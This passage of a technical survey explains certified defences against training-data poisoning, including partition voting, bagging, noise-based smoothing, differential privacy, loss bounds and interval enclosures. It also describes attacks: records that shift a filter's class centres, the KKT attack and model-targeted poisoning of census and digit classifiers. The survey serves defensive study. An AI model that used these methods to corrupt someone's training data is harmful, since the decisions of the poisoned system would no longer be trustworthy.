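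Rezaei and colleagues also tested boosting, an idea they credit to an anonymous reviewer. The analyst trains several networks on each part from different random seeds and averages their scores to get that part's vote. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that were classified correctly and certified with k = 50.

| Method | Models trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
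|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
| Finite aggregation | 1,600 | 61.31% | 50.31% | 36.03% | 19.93% |
| Finite aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.56% | 52.55% | 38.83% | 21.97% |
| Boosted parts with run-off | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |
| Boosted parts with run-off | 1,600 | 65.99% | 61.51% | 56.13% | 47.61% |

Most of the gain in the last row comes from boosting, because the run-off adds at most 3.70 percentage points to boosted parts on CIFAR-10. The jump from 27.47% to 47.61% when the number of seeds doubles is surprising. On a traffic-sign dataset, the same doubling raised the share certified against 20 changes only from 57.97% to 58.38%. It would be wise to repeat the CIFAR-10 result before relying on it.

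The run-off requires no extra training. With 250 parts, Rezaei and colleagues took about 3 hours on one graphics processor to train models on separate parts for use with a run-off, and 47.3 hours to train them for finite aggregation with d = 16. The run-off slightly lowers accuracy on clean data because it also counts votes from models that perform poorly on the given input.

### A vote among random subsamples

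Bagging trains each model on a random subsample, drawn with replacement, and predicts the label that gets the most votes from the models. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* uses the votes to estimate p, the probability that a model trained on a random subsample outputs the most likely label, and q, the probability that it outputs the second most likely label.

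For insertions the bound takes only a few lines. Suppose an adversary adds m records to n existing ones and each subsample has s records. A subsample contains none of the added records with probability c = (n/(n + m))^s, and it is then an ordinary clean subsample. At worst, all the other subsamples produce models that vote for the rival. The leader's probability is then cp and the rival's cq + 1 − c, so the leader stays ahead if c(1 + p − q) exceeds 1. This holds as long as

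m < n[(1 + p − q)^(1/s) − 1].

With 50,000 records, subsamples of 1,000, and probabilities of 0.68 for the leader and 0.20 for the rival, bagging has a certified budget of 19 added records. A vote among 50 separate parts with the same shares certifies at most 12, because an adversary can aim each record at a part that votes for the leader. In bagging, an added record enters subsamples at random, and some of those already voted for the rival.

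The analyst cannot train a model on every possible subsample, so they have to estimate p and q. If sampling error leaves the analyst with guaranteed bounds of only 0.60 on p and 0.27 on q, the certified budget in the example falls to 14. The certificate also has a chance of being wrong, typically 0.1% for a whole test set. Wang and colleagues point out that this risk builds up in a deployed system, which keeps receiving new inputs.

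Published comparisons between bagging and training on separate parts of the data depend on how changes are counted. With ten changes on CIFAR-10, separate parts certified more than 46% of test images as correct and bagging less than 40%. But the bagging figure covers replacements, each of which counts as two changes for separate parts, a deletion and an insertion. On MNIST, bagging certified 91.1% against 100 changes of any kind. Separate parts certified 92.11% against 100 insertions or deletions, but only 86.45% against 200, the equivalent of 100 replacements.

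For a given p and q, no larger certificate is possible without further assumptions about the learner. For any larger budget, one can construct a learner with those same probabilities whose vote an adversary can tie or overturn. The slack arises because the certificate must hold even for a learner that switches to the rival whenever its subsample contains a single added record, and real learners are rarely so fragile.

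### Noise in the training data

Bagging is a case of randomized smoothing, in which the analyst randomizes the dataset in some way, trains on the result, repeats this many times and outputs the most frequent label. If changing some records barely alters the distribution of randomized datasets, it also barely alters the probabilities of the labels.

Early versions added random noise to the labels or features. Levine and Feizi describe a 2020 method by Rosenfeld and colleagues that flips each training label with a fixed probability. For linear classifiers, a formula gives the average over all possible flips, so the certificate has no sampling error. But the method classified fewer than 60% of MNIST digits correctly even on clean data. Weber and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the features instead. Their largest reported certificate on 13,007 MNIST images covered a total change equivalent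 to two pixels.

Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every feature, and the trained classifiers output one label with probability 0.9 and the only other label with probability 0.1. An adversary alters existing records by a total Euclidean distance of rσ. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Between the noisy datasets with and without the alteration, it is 2Φ(r/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Neither label's probability can change by more than this, so the decision stands if the total variation distance is below 0.4, or r is below about 1.05.

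A more careful calculation extends the limit to 1.28. The worst case is a learner that outputs the leader on exactly the 90% of noised datasets that least resemble the altered ones. Its probability of outputting the leader on altered data is Φ(1.28 − r), which is above one half until r reaches 1.28. No certificate based only on the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 can exceed 1.28, because such a learner might exist. As with bagging, the remaining slack comes from the difference between this contrived learner and the real one.

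Adding noise only to features or labels does not protect against insertions. A noised dataset of n + 1 records can never equal a noised dataset of n records, so their distributions do not overlap. An insertion certificate requires randomness that can leave the added record out, such as subsampling.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Applying this m times gives the group property, a factor of at most e^(mε) for m records. (Some definitions compare datasets in which one record has been replaced, and these do not directly cover insertions.)

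Let ε = 0.1, and let the outcomes "pass" and "fail" have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. With m added records, "pass" has a probability of at least 0.9e^(−0.1m) and "fail" at most 0.1e^(0.1m). The lower bound for "pass" exceeds the upper bound for "fail" as long as e^(0.2m) is below 9, so comparing probability ratios certifies up to ten added records. The guarantee covers only which outcome is more probable, and a single run still returns "fail" some of the time.

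If these are the only two outcomes, the same guarantee certifies 16 added records. At m = 11 the two bounds are both about 0.30, but they cannot both be attained because the probabilities must sum to 1. The decision therefore holds as long as the probability of "fail" stays below one half, and its upper bound, 0.1e^(0.1m), does so up to m = 16.

The group property assumes that every added record has the largest effect that privacy allows, always in the same direction. This happens for a simple count. Suppose the result is "pass" if ones outnumber zeros, and the analyst adds Laplace noise of scale 10 to the lead of ones over zeros, which is private with ε = 0.1. "Pass" has probability 0.9 when the lead is 16.1 above the threshold. Each added zero reduces the lead by one, so 16 zeros are safe and 17 would flip the decision.

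The compounding is much too pessimistic for network training, which involves many noisy steps on random batches. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that a 2019 privacy-based certificate by Ma and colleagues certified no test inputs against 100 changes, even on the easy task of telling ones from sevens. Later work reduced the slack. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) credit Liu and colleagues (2023) with a better analysis of groups of records for training with Gaussian noise and random batches. They also describe how Saxena and colleagues (2026) use a procedure's whole privacy profile, which is a curve of guarantees instead of a single ε.

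### Combining subsampling with noise

Rose and Oprea's framework, from October 2026, covers procedures that subsample the records and then add noise to features, labels and the test input. The analyst first bounds the f-divergence between the randomised datasets before and after an attack. An f-divergence, such as total variation, measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging a convex function f of the ratio of their probabilities. A small optimisation then finds the worst-case probabilities for the leader, the rival and all other labels within that divergence of the observed ones. If the leader is still ahead under those probabilities, the decision is certified.

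The divergence is hard to compute directly because there are so many possible subsamples. Rose and Oprea group the subsamples by how many altered records they contain, bound the divergence for each group, and average the bounds, weighted by probability. For example, suppose an adversary has altered 1% of the records and each subsample has 100. About 37% of subsamples contain no altered record. The certificate for plain bagging assumes the adversary controls the votes from the other 63%, so it cannot certify any decision against this attack, even a unanimous one. If each alteration moves a record by at most one standard deviation of the noise, a subsample with one altered record contributes a total variation of at most 0.38 instead of 1, and one with two contributes at most 0.52. The average over all subsamples is then 0.29, which certifies any decision with a lead above 0.58.

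The framework thus tightens certificates against alterations of limited size, and it matches the earlier bagging certificate for replacements exactly when the size is unlimited. Rose and Oprea tested it on MNIST using noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The certificates were substantially larger than plain bagging's when each altered image could move by a distance of at most 1. They were nearly the same at a distance of 2, because one altered image in a subsample then contributes a total variation of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. The gain was clearest for backdoor attacks on the task of telling ones from sevens. With 2% of records altered, the framework still certified more than 45% of test images as correct, while Gaussian noise without subsampling certified essentially none once more than 0.5% of records were altered.

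None of this helps against insertions, which the threat model excludes. An added record can have any features, so there is no small distance for the method to use, and the bagging bound is still the relevant one. The method also takes a lot of computation (10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10), and the noise lowers accuracy. Label noise helped only on two-class tasks.

### How much any learner could tolerate

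*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any learner can withstand. For a given input, let n be the smallest number of clean records from which some learner predicts the right label with a fixed probability, say 75%. The conjecture is that with N training records, an adversary can reduce any reasonable learner to guessing on that input by inserting and deleting on the order of N/n records.

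If the conjecture is right, voting over separate parts is close to the best possible. With n records in each part, there are N/n parts. If the most data-efficient learner achieves a lead of a fixed share g of the votes, the vote tolerates (g/2)(N/n) changes, which matches the limit up to a constant factor. That constant matters in practice, because with 50 parts and a lead of 0.48 the vote certifies 12 changes, and the conjecture does not establish whether a better design could certify 20 or 500.

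The conjecture also suggests improving certificates by finding learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues trained the models on randomly transformed copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the models reached the same accuracy with half the data, so the analyst could double the number of parts, and the certified budgets roughly doubled. On traffic signs, the budgets more than tripled.

The argument behind the conjecture compares two possible worlds in which the right label differs. If the total variation distance between their record distributions is δ, telling the worlds apart takes at least on the order of 1/δ clean records. An adversary who alters, on average, δN of the N records can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other. Wang and colleagues present proofs for three kinds of task. In one, the inputs fall into k perfect clusters and the learner only has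 to find each cluster's label. Learning one cluster's label takes about k records, and altering about 1/k of the data is enough to prevent it.

The argument has a gap when labels are noisy, because telling the worlds apart may take far more than 1/δ records. For example, suppose a learner sees a million tosses of a coin that lands on one side 51% of the time, and predicts the more common side. The coin is biased towards heads in one world and tails in the other, and δ is 0.02. An adversary can make the counts equal by adding about 20,000 tosses of the rarer side. The data then look the same in both worlds, so any learner can only guess. A simple majority withstands any smaller number of additions, so no learner can do better.

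The conjecture predicts a much lower limit. Being right 75% of the time takes about 1,100 clean tosses, so N/n is about 900, which is about 23 times smaller than what the majority tolerates. For a coin with a 50.1% bias, it is about 230 times smaller. No single constant can cover all such coins, so the conjecture appears too pessimistic for noisy labels. For one of the three tasks, which has overlapping Gaussian classes, the proof gives only a lower bound on n, so it does not rule out the same discrepancy. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) names only the other two tasks as rigorously proven. A majority of tosses is itself a vote among parts of one record each, so the coin is not evidence against voting. But it suggests that parts large enough for accurate models can be larger than robustness requires.

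Both the conjecture and the certified shares treat each input as if the adversary could use the whole budget against it. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* argues that this overestimates the effect of attacks on a whole test set, because different inputs may require different added records. In the finite-aggregation experiments, the difference between the per-input and whole-set guarantees was small for a single change. On CIFAR-10 with 50 separate parts, 67.85% of test images were individually certified as correct, and accuracy over the whole test set could not fall below 68.79%.

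### Optimal error rates when the adversary knows the target

In targeted poisoning, an adversary sees both the training data and the input to be classified, then alters a share η of the records. Hanneke and colleagues (2022) showed that when some rule in the learner's class solves the task perfectly, the lowest achievable error is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that when no rule is perfect, the lowest achievable excess over the best rule's error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 2 and η = 0.1%, dη is 0.002 and √(dη) is 0.045, so targeted attacks can do much more harm when no rule is perfect.

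A coin example again shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and must predict the next one, whose outcome the adversary already knows. The majority usually leads by 200 tosses or fewer, so an adversary who can alter slightly more than 100 tosses can nearly always make the majority wrong. This raises the error from 50% to about 98%. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has a weakness of this kind.

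A randomised learner avoids it by raising its probability of predicting heads gradually from 0 to 1 as the share of heads passes through a band of width about √η around one half. Altering a share η of the tosses then changes this probability by only about η/√η, which is √η. Predicting at random inside the band also lowers accuracy by at most about √η when no tosses are altered. No learner can do much better, because its probability of predicting heads has to rise from near 0 to near 1 somewhere close to one half, and a narrower band gives each altered toss a larger effect. Chornomaz and colleagues use a learner of this type that resembles a standard tool of differential privacy, and they prove that the same rate is achievable even when the adversary can see the learner's random choices in advance.

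These rates are averages over datasets and inputs, for an adversary who alters records instead of adding them, so they do not certify any particular decision. The result about deterministic learners is consistent with the certificates for voting, which is deterministic, because the error approaches 1 only when the labels are close to evenly split, and the lead in the vote is then usually too small to certify much.

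## Guarantees computed for an unmodified training procedure

Voting and noise limit an added record's influence by changing the training procedure. To certify an unmodified procedure, an analyst has to calculate how much added records could change the trained model. The exact calculation is usually infeasible, so analysts compute an upper bound instead. How loose the bound is depends on which outcomes the method includes that no added records could produce.

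### A bound on the loss with a matching attack

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) considers an adversary who sees the clean data and adds records equal to a fraction ε of its size. The analyst discards every record outside a feasible set, then trains a classifier on the rest by minimising a convex loss (one where any local minimum is also a global minimum). The paper bounds the classifier's average loss on new inputs, so it does not certify any single decision.

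For any parameter value θ, let U(θ) be the average loss on the clean records plus ε times the largest loss of any feasible record at θ. The trained model minimises the total loss on clean and added records, so its total cannot exceed the total at θ, which is at most U(θ). Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean records alone is also at most U(θ). The analyst can therefore try many values of θ and use the smallest U(θ) as the bound.

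Suppose 100 exam scores all equal 0.60, the loss is the squared distance from the estimate, and an adversary may add 20 scores between 0 and 1. At an estimate of 0.60, the genuine scores add no loss and the worst added score is 0, so U is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. U falls to 0.063 at an estimate of 0.55 and reaches its minimum of 0.060 at 0.50. Adding 20 zeros moves the mean to 0.50 and produces a total loss of 0.060, so the bound on the total cannot be lower.

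Steinhardt and colleagues compute the bound and the attack with one algorithm. It starts from some model, finds the feasible record with the highest loss, adds it to the attack, adjusts the model to reduce U, and repeats until the budget runs out. Online-learning procedures like this one have a guaranteed bound on regret, the learner's excess loss over the best single model in hindsight. The gap between the smallest U and the total loss under the collected attack is at most the average regret per added record, which approaches zero as the number of added records grows.

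However, the total includes the added records' own loss, so the bound allows for impossible outcomes. In the exam, the 20 zeros account for 0.050 of the 0.060, and the loss on the genuine scores is only 0.010. But the bound allows for a model whose entire loss falls on the genuine scores. If the pass mark is 0.50, the estimate produces a fail only if its loss on the genuine scores exceeds 0.010. The bound rules this out for two added scores but not for three, even though 20 cannot produce a fail.

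The bound also relies on two approximations. The clean training loss must be close to the loss on new inputs, which requires enough data and suitable regularisation, and discarding outliers must not remove clean records that matter to the model. If either fails, the guarantee may not hold, so it is weaker than a strict certificate.

### Images, text and a filter that moves

In the experiments, the feasible set consists of records close enough to the centre of their own class, both in overall distance and along the line joining the two class centres. The classifier is a support vector machine trained with the hinge loss, which is zero for inputs classified correctly by a wide enough margin and at least 1 for misclassified ones. Any upper bound on the average hinge loss is therefore also an upper bound on the error rate.

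Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres, which added records cannot move. They tested it on 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 (MNIST-1-7) and on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 images of dogs and fish. On both datasets, the attack's training loss matched the upper bound. The trained model fitted the added records almost perfectly, except when there were few of them, so the loss on those records made little difference to the bound. With added records equal to 30% of the clean data, the certified limits on test error were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish, and no attack they tried raised test error above 4%.

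For text, the gap was large. The Enron data contain 4,137 emails and the IMDB data 25,000 film reviews, described by which words they contain. The bound ignores the requirement that word counts be whole numbers, so the worst record may contain 0.4 of a word. The attack must use whole numbers, and Steinhardt and colleagues could only approximate the best ones. The gap therefore arises because the bound is loose and the attack may be suboptimal. Even so, adding 750 reviews to the IMDB data, or 3%, raised the test error from 12% to 23%. IMDB has 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to the label, which leaves an adversary plenty of room to construct harmful reviews that pass the filter.

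In practice the analyst has to estimate the true class centres from data that include the added records. Suppose the filter discards exam scores more than 0.30 from the mean. If the mean is fixed at the true value of 0.60, the lowest score it keeps is 0.30, and it takes 51 of these to bring the average below 0.50. If the analyst recomputes the mean from all the scores, 34 copies of 0.198 are enough, because they lower the mean to 0.498, which puts them just inside the filter.

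The effect on the image data was severe.

| Dataset | Error without added records | Highest error found, fixed filter, 30% added | Certified limit, fixed filter, 30% added | Error under attack, re-estimated filter, 30% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1% | at most 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1% | at most 4% | 10% | 22% |

On MNIST-1-7, the attack placed almost all its records at a single location. This shifted a class centre and rotated the line along which the filter measures distance, so the filter accepted records far outside the original feasible set. The upper bound is also harder to compute. Two attacks may each pass the filter they produce while an equal mixture of them does not, so the online-learning argument no longer guarantees that the upper bound matches the loss the attack achieves. For additions of up to 5%, Steinhardt and colleagues could still bound the training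 loss on MNIST-1-7 by 0.12.

Computing the bound requires the clean dataset, which an analyst defending a live system does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the bound to compare defences at the design stage. The bound also requires a convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks, where an adversary might steer training into a bad local minimum.

### Enclosing every parameter that training could reach

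Abstract Gradient Training does not require convexity, because it follows the training steps. Gradient descent starts from initial parameters and repeatedly subtracts the average gradient of a batch of records, multiplied by a learning rate. Sosnin and colleagues track a lower and an upper limit for each parameter during training. At each step they bound every record's gradient over all parameter values within the current limits, allow for the worst changes to the batch, and update the limits. After the last step, they check whether the decision is the same for every parameter setting within the final limits.

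The allowance for changes depends on the threat model. If n records may be missing, the largest possible average gradient comes from dropping the n smallest gradients. If an adversary may perturb n records slightly, the calculation adds the n largest increases that such perturbations could cause. An arbitrary new record could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so certifying against such records requires the training procedure to clip each component of every record's gradient to between −κ and κ. The certificate then applies only to training with clipping.

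The published rule for arbitrary records covers replacing records in a batch of fixed size. For the rule to cover insertion, the divisor must grow with the batch, and the added record must not push later records into different batches. Training on the whole dataset at every step satisfies the second condition.

Suppose the dataset has nine exam scores of 0.60 and the adversary may add one score between 0 and 1. The model is a single estimate θ, which starts at 0.50. The loss on a score z is half the squared distance between θ and z, so the gradient is θ − z, which training clips to between −0.2 and 0.2. The learning rate is 0.5.

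In the first step, each genuine score has gradient −0.10. The added score contributes between −0.2 and 0.2, so the average over ten records is between −0.11 and −0.07. Subtracting half of this average from 0.50 gives an estimate between 0.535 and 0.555. Both limits are exact, because adding a score of 0 produces the lower one and adding a score of 1 produces the upper one.

In the second step, θ − 0.60 is between −0.065 and −0.045, and the average gradient is between −0.0785 and −0.0205. Interval arithmetic computes the lower limit by subtracting half of the highest gradient from the lowest estimate, 0.535, which gives 0.545. The upper limit is 0.555 + 0.039 = 0.594. The real range is only 0.554 to 0.585. The computed range includes impossible outcomes because it combines an estimate with a gradient that belongs to a different estimate. At an estimate of 0.535, the genuine scores have gradient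 −0.065, but the calculation uses −0.045, which belongs to an estimate of 0.555.

| Training steps | Range with one real added score | Interval enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.535 to 0.555 | 0.535 to 0.555 |
| 2 | 0.554 to 0.585 | 0.545 to 0.594 |
| 4 | 0.571 to 0.611 | 0.515 to 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.574 to 0.616 | 0.475 to 0.715 |
| 7 | 0.577 to 0.620 | 0.321 to 0.876 |
| 10 | 0.578 to 0.622 | 0.021 to 1.176 |

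If the pass mark is 0.50, the enclosure certifies a pass for up to four steps but not for five or more, even though no added score can bring the estimate below 0.535 after any step.

### Why the enclosure grows during training

Real training pulls different estimates towards the same answer. In the example, each training step multiplies the difference between two estimates by 0.55, but the interval calculation multiplies the width of the enclosure by 1.45 and then adds the new uncertainty from the added record. From the eighth step, clipping limits the growth to 0.2 per step, but by then the enclosure is too wide to be useful.

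A smaller learning rate does not help, because training then needs more steps. With very small steps, the interval calculation widens any early uncertainty by about the same factor as training reduces the initial error. If training reduces the error to a hundredth of its original size, the calculation widens the early uncertainty about a hundredfold, unless clipping limits the growth. For some losses, an analyst can bound the final minimum directly, without following the training path, as Kim does for refitted treatment-effect estimates.

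With several parameters, the calculation also uses the worst records for each parameter separately. The record that raises one parameter most may barely affect another, but the enclosure allows for the largest change in both at once. The worst records may also differ between batches, so a certificate that covers n changed records in the whole dataset allows for n in every batch. If changed records are spread at random over the batches, a larger total is probably safe, but an online adversary could concentrate them in one batch.

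Sosnin and colleagues measured the looseness on a small problem where they could also try every attack. They trained a support vector machine with ten parameters for 14 steps on 128 points in two interleaved half-moons, and the adversary could flip one label. The table gives the total width of the ten parameter ranges and the computing time in seconds. Considering several steps together means computing the limits for all of them in one optimisation instead of resetting to a box after each step.

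| Bounding method | One step at a time | Five steps together | All 14 steps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 (2) | – | – |
| Linear relaxation | 311.3 (66) | 243.7 (86) | 207.7 (157) |
| Quadratic relaxation | 296.4 (4,418) | 233.5 (30,689) | 201.9 (33,157) |
| Exact mixed-integer constraints | 198.5 (290) | 52.2 (54,634) | 15.3 (3,240) |

Trying every label flip confirmed that the ranges in the last cell are exact, since some flip reaches each end of each range. Interval arithmetic overstates the total width by a factor of 22. Computing each step exactly but still replacing the result with a box afterwards reduces the width only to 198.5, which is 13 times too large. Most of the error thus comes from discarding, between steps, information about which parameter values occur together and which label the adversary flipped.

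Even the exact ranges leave some decisions uncertified. The final box includes combinations that pair one parameter's value after one label flip with another parameter's value after a different flip. Sosnin and colleagues found a small area of inputs where these combinations prevented certification, although no label flip changed the prediction.

### Certified results on larger datasets

Only interval arithmetic was fast enough for the larger experiments. Training with it typically took less than twice as long, but the guarantees required short training or large batches. A larger batch helps because n changed records have less effect on its average gradient.

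On a household electricity dataset with about two million records, Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units in a single pass, using batches of 10,000. They obtained informative limits on the prediction error even when an adversary could alter every record in a batch, as long as each alteration was small. The limits became looser with wider or deeper networks and higher learning rates. Depth loosens them because each layer's interval feeds into the next, in computing both the output and the gradient.

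The MNIST digits were harder because there are ten classes. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, converts the class scores into probabilities that sum to 1, but interval arithmetic bounds each probability separately. If ten classes have equal scores, each uncertain by 1 in either direction, the upper limit on each probability is 0.45, and the ten limits sum to 4.5. The gradient bounds therefore allow for combinations of probabilities that no model could output.

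Sosnin and colleagues therefore reduced each image to 32 features and trained a linear classifier for only three steps, each on all 60,000 images. They considered only label changes, so the adversary could not influence the choice of features. For small numbers of changed labels, the certified accuracy was higher than with Rosenfeld and colleagues' earlier method, which flips training labels at random. A vote among 3,000 models trained on separate parts of the data did better at every number of changed labels tested, but training those models took about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for the enclosure.

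Fine-tuning is a more favourable case because the analyst trains only the last layers, and only briefly. Sosnin and colleagues took a network trained to tell healthy retinal scans from two types of abnormal scan and fine-tuned it on a third type, drusen, which made up half of each batch of 6,000. With up to about 600 mislabelled drusen scans per batch, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's. With small changes to the images instead, it fell to that level at about 500 altered scans.

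They also fine-tuned the last layers of a network that predicts steering angles from road images, using a video with difficult lighting. An adversary could slightly shift up to 300 of the recorded angles. Fine-tuning reduced the prediction error, but the guaranteed limit on the error rose with the number of shifted angles and depended strongly on the size of each shift.

These certificates do not require a special learner, but the analyst still has to choose a training procedure that suits the calculation. Classifiers are not usually trained with three steps on the full dataset, and clipping may lower accuracy. The proof also assumes that the initial parameters, the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate are fixed. If the analyst chooses the learning rate by testing models on data that include added records, those records can influence the model in a way the certificate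 does not cover, just as they can change K in a nearest-neighbours classifier.

### Comparing the enclosure with attacks

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) compared the enclosure with simple attacks. In one experiment on the electricity data, the adversary could slightly change the features of 2,000 records in each batch of 10,000. It tried to push selected parameters in chosen directions. The attacked parameters stayed close to their original paths, while the enclosure was much wider.

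In another experiment, the adversary tried to stop the network from learning one target record by replacing some records in the batch at every step with randomly labelled copies of the target. To test the opposite limit, the researchers used correctly labelled copies, which made the network learn the target faster. In both cases, the loss on the target stayed well within the certified limits. On the retinal scans, random mislabelling reduced accuracy substantially, but the result stayed within the limits.

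Weak attacks may account for part of the gap, because random labels and randomly chosen records are unlikely to be the worst an adversary could do. On the half-moons, where exhaustive search was possible, interval arithmetic caused most of the gap. The enclosure is therefore likely to be loose on the larger datasets too, but we can't infer how loose from the half-moons result.

### Decision trees when the data may already be contaminated

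Steinhardt and colleagues' bound and the insertion example above both start from a clean dataset. Drews and colleagues instead ask the removal question, which requires no assumption about what a malicious record could look like. Abstract Gradient Training can also address this question with its rule for missing records, which needs no clipping. On a half-moons dataset of 3,000 points, that rule gave tighter bounds than the rules for perturbed features, changed labels or replaced records.

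Gradient methods do not apply to decision trees, because a tree learner chooses among separate tests and removing a few records can change which test it chooses. Drews and colleagues use abstract interpretation, a technique from program verification that runs a program on a description of many inputs at once. Their tool, Antidote, runs the tree learner on a description of every dataset that could remain after removing up to n records. An input follows only one path from the root of a tree to a leaf, so Antidote builds only that part of each tree.

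At each level, the learner splits the records using the test with the lowest score. Each test divides the records into two groups, and its score is the sum of each group's size multiplied by its impurity. For two classes with shares p and q of a group, the impurity is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), which is zero if all the records in the group have the same label.

In the earlier example of 13 numbers, the test "at most 10" puts seven white and two black records in the lower group and four black ones in the upper group. The lower group has an impurity of 0.346 and the upper group has an impurity of 0, so the test's score is 9 × 0.346 = 3.11. If up to two records are missing, the upper group still contributes nothing, and the score is between 0 and 3.11.

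Plain interval arithmetic gives a much higher limit. The white share is between 5/7 and 1, and the black share is between 0 and 2/7. Treating each factor separately gives an impurity of up to 4/7, and multiplying this by the largest group size, nine, gives 5.14. This limit is higher because the calculation combines values that cannot occur together. A black share of 2/7 occurs only when two white records are missing, which leaves seven records in the group. The calculation also takes p and 1 − p from different datasets.

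Because the limit is loose, Antidote may have to consider extra tests. Suppose a rival test never scores below 4. No removal of two records can make it the better choice, but Antidote cannot rule it out because the upper limit for the first test is 5.14. Antidote then has to follow both tests, and it certifies the input only if all the paths lead to the same label. In a deeper tree this can happen at every level, so the number of paths may grow quickly, and a single spurious path with a different label is enough to prevent a certificate.

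Despite this, Drews and colleagues certified many test inputs across five datasets, in some cases when more than 1% of the training records might have been planted. Each certificate covers a single input, so every new input requires another run of the analysis.

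## Attack searches and exact solutions

When a computed bound fails to certify a decision, the analyst can look for an attack or try to solve the problem exactly. A successful attack is easy to check by adding the records, rerunning the pipeline and seeing whether the decision changes. The check doesn't depend on how the records were found, so even a search method with no guarantees can produce conclusive evidence that the decision can be flipped. The added records have to be feasible, and the rerun has to include every step of the real pipeline, such as filtering and the choice of settings. If training is random, the decision may sometimes change without any added records, so the analyst should compare several runs with and without them.

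A failed search does not prove that no attack exists. In the exam with 100 scores, a mean of 0.60 and a pass mark of 0.50, adding 21 zeros changes the result from a pass to a fail. Suppose an analyst tries sets of 21 scores drawn at random between 0 and 1. A set succeeds only if its scores sum to less than 0.5, which happens about once in 10²⁶ attempts, so the analyst would almost certainly find no attack.

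### Why searches miss attacks

Finding the worst records is a two-level optimisation problem. The outer problem is to choose the records that do the most damage, and the inner problem is to train a model on them. Every candidate set needs its own training run, and usually no formula links the records to the trained model, so most searches rely on shortcuts.

One shortcut is to start from some set of records and repeatedly make the small change that increases the damage most. This can end at a local optimum, where no small change helps but a very different record would do more damage. Suppose a regression line through the origin has slope 1, the squared explanatory values sum to 100, and the decision stands if the slope is at least 0.5. An adversary may add one record with outcome 5 and any explanatory value x between −10 and 10. The new slope is (100 + 5x)/(100 + x²). A search that starts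 at x = 6 moves up to x = 10, where the slope is 0.75, and stops there. At x = −10 the slope is 0.25, which flips the decision, but the search would have to pass through values of x that do less damage to get there.

Another shortcut is to rank records by their influence functions. Influence functions ignore interactions between records, so the search can discard records that are harmful only in combination.

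Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, give an example of one search failing where another succeeds. They used Adult, a set of census records, to train classifiers to predict whether someone has a high income. The adversary wanted a particular group of low-income people to be classified as high-income. With 1,630 records added to a training set of 15,682, their own attack reduced a logistic regression's accuracy on the group from 100% to 0.5%. With as many added records, the KKT attack (Koh and colleagues, 2018) reduced it only to 95.8%. The KKT attack replaces the training problem with the conditions that its solution must satisfy, which for logistic regression produces an optimisation problem with many local optima. An analyst who had tried only the KKT attack might have concluded that the group was safe.

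Sometimes the results show that a search has failed. Against a support vector machine and a different group, the KKT attack reduced accuracy to 1.1% with about 1,490 added records, but only to 15.4% with 1,866. An adversary can always use fewer records than the budget allows, so the search with 1,866 records must have missed a better attack. Neither the KKT attack nor Suya and colleagues' attack was always stronger. When the aim was a 15% error rate on MNIST-1-7, the KKT attack reduced a support vector machine's accuracy to 82.7%, while the other reduced it to 85.9%.

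### Steering training towards a chosen model

Suya and colleagues split the adversary's task into two steps. The adversary first picks a target model that makes the desired mistakes, then adds records until training produces a model close to it. The second step is a loop in which the adversary trains a model on the current data, adds the feasible record whose loss under that model most exceeds its loss under the target model, and repeats. In the exam, with a target estimate below 0.50, the loop adds zeros.

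For convex losses with suitable regularisation, this loop converges to any target that some dataset could produce. The remaining distance, measured as the largest difference in loss on any feasible record, shrinks roughly in proportion to (log T)/T after T additions. The second step therefore does not get stuck in a local optimum, provided that the adversary can always find the record with the largest loss difference. The first step, choosing the target, has no such guarantee. Suya and colleagues used a heuristic for it, and a poorly chosen target wastes records. Failing to reach one target within the budget does not show that other models that would flip the decision are also out of reach.

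### How many records a target model requires

The same work gives a lower bound on the number of added records needed to produce a given target model. Let L be the total loss on the clean data and ℓ the loss on one record. If training produces the target θ*, then no other model θ can have a lower total loss on the clean and added records together. On the clean data alone, θ may be better than θ* by L(θ*) − L(θ), and the added records have to make up this difference. Ignoring regularisation, this gives

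number of added records ≥ [L(θ*) − L(θ)] / [largest possible value of ℓ(θ; z) − ℓ(θ*; z) for a feasible record z].

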